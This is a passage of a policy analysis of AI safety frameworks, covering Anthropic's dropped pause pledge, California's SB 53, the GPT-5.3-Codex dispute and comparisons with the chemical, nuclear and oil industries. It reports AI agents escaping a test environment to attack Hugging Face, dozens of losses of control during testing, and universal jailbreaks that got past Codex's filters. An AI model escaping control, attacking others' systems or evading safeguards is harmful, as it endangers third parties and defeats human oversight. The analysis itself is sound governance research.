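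The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it didn't score what each company was doing before it signed. It doesn't test a promise to hold back a dangerous model either, because the White House list didn't include one.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' pledge to publish safety frameworks is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline. Six of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the first ten days of February, so the deadline evidently had some effect. One of the six, xAI, published only a draft, which it didn't finalise until August.

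Four more organisations had signed by then, and two of them had frameworks, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. In March 2025 METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not written a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

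*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the total was still twelve a year later. Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences for the other signatories. Several of them, including Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax, release open models, where mistakes are hardest to undo.

Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, found that most companies had not done everything they promised. Those it named included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which hadn't.

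### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most closely watched voluntary pledge was Anthropic's. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover competitors with weaker safeguards.

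Anthropic followed much of the policy while it was in force. In May 2025 it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a new model, although it was not sure the model had reached the threshold for them. The safeguards included filters that check questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is decent evidence that a voluntary pledge can make a company spend money on safety.

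In October 2024 Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which is plausible. But it addressed some of them by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month the stricter security standard first applied, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

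Another threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to pause.

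| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay promised only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was less careful | Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
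| Existing safeguards on biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Safety case due once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, at which AI progress doubles in speed; a safety case is only an industry recommendation |
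| Public reporting | Key information about tests and deployment | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

The two promises to delay are narrower than they look, because they apply only to models that could double the speed of AI progress.

#### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post accompanying the new version. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few were persuaded by such uncertain evidence, and American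 politics had turned toward competitiveness.

The stricter safeguards planned for later models also looked too demanding for a single company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND study that judged security good enough to stop the most capable governments "currently not possible".

Anthropic relied most heavily on the argument about competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

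This is the same problem the two companies faced in the earlier example about delaying a launch. The argument is respectable, but it mostly supports regulation. Anthropic itself wrote that its industry-wide recommendations would probably be best carried out by having third parties govern all the relevant developers. It also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

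Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that has to pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit it. Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper set out the case for if-then commitments, led the rewrite of the policy.

#### The critics

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but later warmed to it. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Under the old policy, doing so without adequate safeguards would have caused a public outcry. They doubt the public would react the same way if Anthropic published a risk report in which it called the danger unacceptable and then justified the release. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own pledges without adding anything in return.

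They changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and the escape clause had always made it conditional. They thought an honest account of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also thought it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report was heavily redacted and covered a model above the new research threshold, so the company still mostly reviewed its own work. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews.

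Honesty about a promise is valuable, but it doesn't help someone who was relying on the promise. A pledge to pause is supposed to matter when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge when it began to expect that keeping it would be.

A much harsher attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and its newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and founders of other AI companies, who have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic.

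The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, since it removed the promise to pause and downgraded a future security standard to a recommendation. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced with its reasons. The word fits the 2025 footnote about insiders better, although Anthropic recorded that change in its public log. The statement also doesn't mention that the rewrite left the company's existing safeguards in place.

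### The six-week delay

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not appear to require. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It moved the start from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

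Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

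These steps are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without being forced to. They also fit poorly with Anthropic's argument in February. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same, even though Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI may be tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of two to three days, based on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, so the January run can use whatever the company learns. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, full automation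 of AI research would come about two weeks later in the model, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Häggström, who wants AI developers to stop altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of 14 days left him nearly speechless.

Counting days of delay undervalues part of what Anthropic did. Amodei wanted time for security and alignment, and 100 reassigned people could get a lot done in six weeks, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

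It is harder for outsiders to know whether Anthropic gave anything up, because developers rarely publish their training schedules. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was describing a natural gap as a pause. An outright lie would be risky, though, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who could sue, and it has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee.

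Anthropic had made no public promise to delay this model, so the delay isn't an example of a company keeping a pledge. Anthropic alone decides when to resume.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry offers a cleaner test of whether pledges change behaviour than AI, where nearly all the leading Western developers have signed one. In 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For more than a decade, the association didn't require outside certification and had no serious penalty for members who ignored the codes. Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

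King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies. They compared each facility's toxic pollution with the amount they estimated was normal for its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and once it was running, members improved more slowly than non-members.

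Companies chose whether to join, so members might have improved slowly for reasons other than membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) corrected for that choice statistically in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline.

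*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), a companion paper by the same two economists, found almost the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership cut the likelihood of one by about 69 percent. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

If AI companies behave the same way, they will keep pledges that protect themselves and neglect those that mainly protect others. The White House scores don't clearly fit this prediction, because weight security scored lowest even though companies have a strong interest in protecting their own model weights. But that score depends so much on what companies keep secret that it is weak evidence either way.

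Frontier AI companies may keep their pledges better than the chemical studies suggest, because journalists and researchers follow every major release from OpenAI or Anthropic. A small chemical company could benefit from the programme's reputation while few people watched what it did. But the economists could measure pollution only because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic releases. No law requires AI developers to publish a comparable yearly measure of the danger they create, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for longer.

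### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The most encouraging case of an industry policing itself is American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees (1994) studied the institute through interviews and internal documents for his book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

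The institute went much further than any AI pledge. It wrote detailed standards and regularly sent teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect every plant. It graded the plants and announced the grades at a meeting of the chief executives, which embarrassed the heads of badly run utilities in front of their peers. The grades also affected insurance costs. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. However, Rees had no comparison group, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

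Peer pressure had limits even there. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then condemned the utility's management in a letter to the company, whose top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that the institute depended on the commission, which he called the "gorilla in the closet". Managers listened to their peers partly because they knew that a regulator could close their plants.

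AI developers have some of the same reasons to police each other, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But the Frontier Model Forum publishes technical guidance and doesn't inspect or grade its members. Its members also compete directly, whereas most utilities of the period had local monopolies. A utility that closed a plant for repairs lost money but not customers, and operators could share lessons freely. An AI developer would risk much more by letting a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model.

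The American AI industry also lacks a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Developers know from the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models that the government can stop a release. But without a published safety standard, an industry inspector couldn't tell a developer what it must fix to avoid similar controls.

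## Does a legal duty to follow its own plan make a company safer?

Nobody has measured whether SB 53 makes a catastrophe less likely. It took effect only in January 2026, and the events it is meant to prevent are too rare to count. The duty to follow a framework can help only if the framework requires something useful and the company complies. It could also backfire if the threat of punishment leads companies to promise less. There is some evidence on each of these points, and most of it is discouraging.

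### How demanding the frameworks are

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

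| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audit and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap between this score and the median is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

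Companies scored lowest in some of the areas that matter most for catastrophic risk. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". Most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. On the risk of a model escaping control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

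These scores don't show that the companies are reckless. Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more than it writes down. But a law that makes a company follow its written framework can't require good practices that the framework leaves out. It also can't require much where the framework says "may consider" or "as appropriate", phrases that most of the companies used for major decisions such as pausing development.

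### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of whether a company had followed its framework came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" hacking ability under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wasn't certain the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

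OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including filters and account monitoring. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not added safeguards against the model itself going wrong, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group argued that the framework required these for any model with High hacking ability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). If the group was right, OpenAI had broken a promise that was now legally binding.

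OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, had already conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of such a model required these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

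Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

The system card supports the critics more strongly than the argument about wording does. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. Its hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. OpenAI added safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to leave them out. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity afterwards, would not have met the standard for a report on internal deployment risks.

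In OpenAI's favour, that monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave, and an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, found low rates of covert deception. The release may well have been safe, but a company can break its framework without endangering anyone, as Chrysler did with its emissions specifications.

The case therefore depends on how to read one clause. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework, and Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court might read the clause against OpenAI, as courts often read unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them, or it might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a promise that reasonable people read differently. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

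### What SB 53's first year produced

California did sue a frontier developer in 2026, but over a different incident. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The state sued on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

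That second allegation resembles the kind of breach SB 53 was written to punish, but the title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes. The state may also want more than SB 53's small fines, and a nuisance claim lets a court order the company to remove the danger.

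SB 53's incident reporting did worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company has since admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it is still trying to get details of those incidents and accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

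According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake. OpenAI also wants to close part of the gap. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security.

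The law may have done more in its first year than the public record shows. Developers report incidents confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. The office's first anonymised summary and the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Confidential reports may also have led companies to fix problems. Even so, the public learned of the year's most serious known incident without the help of the reporting duty, which is a poor result for a law designed to gather evidence.

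### Why a binding promise gives its author a reason to be vague

A precise promise limits what a company can do later, and a legal duty to keep it raises the expected cost of making it. Suppose a company sees a 20 percent chance that its next model will exceed a 10 percent bioweapons threshold while its filters still leak. Delaying the launch to repair the filters would cost $200 million, as in the earlier example of two rival developers. If the company intends to keep its word, committing to the 10 percent figure has an expected cost of $40 million, which is 20 percent of $200 million. If its framework refers only to "significant" help, the company can launch on time and argue that 12 percent wasn't significant.

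Larger fines make companies more likely to keep their safety promises, but also encourage them to make weaker ones. A company whose only reason to comply was SB 53's $1 million penalty could write the strict threshold, break it and pay the fine, because a delay would cost it $200 million. Legislators could raise the fine until keeping the promise was cheaper than breaking it, but then the company would have a $40 million reason not to make the promise.

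A company may still set a clear threshold because it wants regulators to trust it, because its safety staff insist on one, or because its leaders think it is right. But the lawyers who review the draft will mostly be paid to notice the legal risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, says companies "should think carefully before making voluntary commitments". It advises them to check that any commitments match their legal obligations and what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

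This advice is sensible, and following it might produce more honest promises. However, WilmerHale was writing about the wave of congressional investigations it expected after the November 2026 elections, not about SB 53 in particular. The advice is evidence that companies face pressure to be cautious, but not that any company has changed its framework as a result.

### How the wording has changed

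*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Some changes removed the kind of detail a regulator would need.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold for AI research: progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
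| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Meta, 2026 | No external release of a model at the high risk threshold | Release allowed with strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| xAI, 2026 | Model must be dishonest less than half the time on a named test | General criteria for acceptable risk, without the number |

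Microsoft's change is the clearest sign that legal duties can lead companies to weaken their promises. Microsoft said it was adjusting its review schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European Code both require a yearly review, so Microsoft cut its promise to the legal minimum. The other cases are harder to interpret. DeepMind dropped its figure before SB 53 took effect. Meta's new rule is closer to a standard if-then commitment, which allows a release once the safeguards are good enough. xAI's old test let a model lie in almost half the cases, so losing it matters little.

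The 75 percent figure also leaves out new commitments, of which Zhu counted 173. Together with the commitments that companies strengthened, they number about 250, roughly as many as the 230 existing ones that became weaker, disappeared or moved. These totals don't show whether the gains make up for the losses, because a promise that a company "may" do something counts as much as a promise to stop.

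The numbers also do not establish that SB 53 caused the weakening. In revisions completed before 2026, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 percent in later revisions. With only twelve revisions, a difference that small means little, and Zhu makes no causal claim. Companies were already loosening their promises before any law made them binding. The study is also limited because Anthropic's Claude models helped with the coding and did the repeat checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Different models did mostly agree on the direction of the changes.

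#### One document for the law and another for everything else

Companies can also protect themselves by keeping their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Codex complaint, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and that it aims to meet "baseline legal requirements". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that go beyond the law.

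The two documents overlap, but the duty to follow probably does not now cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. If the Codex dispute happened again, the Attorney General would first have to show that the disputed clause was part of the framework required by law. The state could still sue over a misleading statement, but that is a different and often harder case.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once described planned security audits in some detail, including tests by renowned outside experts and sample checks of whether security controls worked. Zhu found that version 3.0 dropped this passage. The nearest equivalent is now in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". An outsider would find it much harder to prove a breach of this wording than of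 the earlier plans.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally binding framework can be useful. A company that had to put every aspiration into the framework might delete the aspirations, and a stronger voluntary policy is better than none. But separate documents also let companies decide which of their pledges become binding, so SB 53 has not simply turned the old pledges into law, as its supporters might have hoped it would.

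### Do required topics and publication prevent weak promises?

A company must address every required topic, including awkward ones, but its answers can commit it to very little. Carnegie's guide to SB 53 lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law, so officials could still push for more detail.

Publication has given outsiders some ability to check companies' commitments. The Midas Project could complain about Codex only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its system card, and Zhu's comparison also depended on public documents. But few readers will compare two versions line by line, and companies' own explanations don't reliably show what changed. When a revision came with some explanation, a reader could not fully identify 64 percent of the substantive changes from the explanation, and for 30 percent there was no hint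 at all. Weakened commitments were harder to identify than strengthened ones, at 70 percent against 52 percent, though this doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide them.

SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its plan, but the company can do so in general terms without listing what it altered. Zhu proposes making developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take very little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, although it did not do so for version 3.0, its biggest revision.

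### What an auditor can check

How much the Illinois audits can establish will depend on how each framework is worded.

| Wording in the framework | What an auditor can establish | What remains a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No release if more than 10 percent of novices finish the task, unless a red team fails in 100 hours of attempts | Whether the company ran both tests, what they found and whether it released the model anyway | Whether the tests are good ones |
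| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the right people reviewed the evidence and recorded a decision | Whether the risk was low enough |
| Safeguards required if the model has long-range autonomy, with no threshold given | Whether the company ran some tests and consulted its experts | Whether the model has the ability |
| The company "may consider" a pause | Almost nothing, since any decision complies | Whether it should have paused |

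The Codex release shows how much room the second kind of wording leaves. OpenAI's red teamers found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that got past the filter on all six test requests. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop another, which extracted forbidden answers to 78 percent of a set of hacking questions when given up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI's safety group nevertheless found that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because the company could still detect and ban users who got through. That conclusion may be right. An auditor could confirm that the group had seen the results and reached it, but could hardly find that OpenAI had breached its plan.

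Audits of vague frameworks would still be useful. An auditor with access to drafts and meeting records could have found out whether OpenAI's staff interpreted the disputed clause the company's way before the release or adopted that interpretation afterwards, whereas outsiders can only guess. An auditor can also report that a passage is too vague to check, which would embarrass the company and give legislators something specific to fix.

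An auditor normally checks a company's conduct against the framework in force at the time. If the company has quietly loosened a commitment, the auditor checks against the looser version. Auditors would notice the change only if they compared each framework with the previous year's, and a duty to list changes would make that easy.

### Planning laws for pollution and oil spills

Older industries offer better evidence on whether mandatory planning improves behaviour. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, evaluated state pollution-prevention laws that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws set neither a pollution limit nor a method for reducing pollution.

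Fourteen states had adopted such laws, most of them around 1990. Bennear tracked changes in reported toxic releases at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in those states and elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their reported releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, but the effect lasted only about six years. Plants probably found cheap improvements, such as wasting fewer chemicals, when they wrote their first plans, and had fewer left to find later.

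*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. It cautions that closer monitoring could make reported pollution go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Both studies relied on plants' own reports, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

Bennear's result is stronger evidence for a duty to write a framework than for a duty to follow one. Many of these laws, including Massachusetts's, left plants free to ignore their plans. Plants acted on them anyway, presumably because wasting fewer chemicals saved money. AI companies may find similar savings the first time they examine their own security or testing. But postponing a major launch is unlikely to save them money, so they need a legal duty to hold them to that kind of promise.

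A company that has to plan for a disaster it doesn't expect can write a careless plan, as BP did for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. American law required offshore operators to have a response plan, and the federal regulator approved BP's in 2009. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the wildlife to protect, although none of them live in the Gulf. Its list of experts included a scientist who had died in 2005. BP also claimed in the plan that it had enough capacity to deal with a spill of 250,000 barrels a day.

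In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and opened a leak that peaked at about 62,000 barrels a day, a quarter of the worst case in BP's spill response plan. Stopping the flow took 87 days, and skimming ships recovered only about 3 percent of the oil. At a congressional hearing that June, members of the House pointed out that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had nearly identical plans, prepared by the same contractor, and that three of these also mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

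Making BP follow its plan more faithfully would have achieved little, because the plan had no workable response to a deep-water blowout. The regulator's approval didn't help either, since officials had evidently not read the plan very carefully. An AI framework is most likely to have the same weakness in its provisions for a model that escapes control. A company rarely has to use these provisions, and SaferAI found that many of the safeguards they depend on don't exist yet.

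## When is it too early, or too late, for government to fix the rules?

A developer's plan for a model that escapes its control may prove as empty as BP's plan for a blowout. Government could write that part of the plan itself, but officials would be requiring safeguards that mostly don't exist yet. If they fix a rule too early, it may be wrong and stay in force for years, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to harm that even a mediocre rule would have prevented.

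The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Since decision-makers will often be wrong, Collingridge wanted them to prefer choices they could reverse quickly and cheaply.

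Rules can also become locked in, which means they stay in place after evidence or technology has shown them to be wrong, because changing them is slow or difficult. Change gets harder as companies hire staff to comply with a rule, some firms come to like it because it burdens their rivals more, and other governments copy it. Bommasani and colleagues gave California a similar warning, using the early internet to show how first choices about design and governance can constrain later ones.

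In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of wild land to explain why keeping options open has value. A government can't restore the land once a company has built on it, but if it waits, it can still allow building next year, when it may know more about what the land is worth. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even if building looks slightly more profitable on today's forecast.

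For AI, this argument supports whichever choice is easier to undo. If a statute would be very hard to repeal, that is a reason to delay it. But nobody can recall model weights once a developer has posted them online, so a temporary ban on posting them also keeps an option open.

### A two-period example

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The figures below are illustrative, and no one has measured them. Suppose a government can fix a rule now, in period one, or in period two. A rule made now is right with probability 0.6, and a right rule costs nothing. A wrong one costs 10 in each period, including the harm it fails to prevent, and it survives into period two with probability 0.8. The expected cost of acting now is:

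0.4 × 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 7.2

Waiting leads to a loss of 6, which is the harm done in the meantime. A mandated process prevents some of that harm, so its loss is 5. The example assumes that both lead to the right rule in period two. The mandated process therefore has the smallest loss of the three options and the early rule has the largest, even though the early rule is more likely to be right than wrong.

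Now suppose the legislature adds a sunset clause, under which the rule expires unless legislators renew it. If the clause cuts the chance that a wrong rule survives from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected cost falls to 0.4 × 10 × 1.2 = 4.8, and acting now becomes the best choice.

| What changes | Rule now | Rule now with sunset | Wait | Mandated process | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Sunset rule |
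| Early rule is right with probability 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Sunset rule |
| Early rule is right with probability 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Mandated process |
| The danger is half as great | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Waiting and mandated process |
| The danger is twice as great | 11.5 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | Sunset rule |
| Nobody learns anything by period two | 7.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | Sunset rule |

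The two rows about danger also assume that harm makes up 6 of the wrong rule's 10 and 4 of the mandated process's 5. They treat the rest as the cost of compliance, which stays the same however dangerous AI is. Waiting ties for the best choice when the danger is small and is the worst choice when the danger is large. This is probably why people who disagree about the danger so often disagree about timing too.

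The case for an early rule depends just as much on how likely the rule is to be right. Even without a sunset clause, an early rule beats the mandated process if that likelihood is above 72 percent. A legislator who thinks the right bioweapons test is already known should want to require it now.

The last row is the most awkward for supporters of a mandated process, because their case depends on lawmakers learning from it. If lawmakers in period two are still only 60 percent likely to choose the right rule, accepting the harm in period one has gained them nothing. On these figures, evidence from the mandated process must raise that chance to about 76 percent for the process to beat an early rule with no sunset clause. That improvement can't be taken for granted, since SB 53's reporting duty did not capture the most serious known incident of its first year.

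The example makes the sunset clause look better than it should, since it assumes legislators always renew a good rule. It also uses a fixed number for survival, which in practice depends on who can change the rule and whether they want to.

### Compute thresholds as a test of lock-in

Compute thresholds are the best place to look for lock-in, because they are the oldest precise numbers in frontier AI law. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Schuett and colleagues noted that this threshold covered only systems more advanced than any then in existence. The European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act at around the same time, chose a threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report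 serious incidents and protect it from theft.

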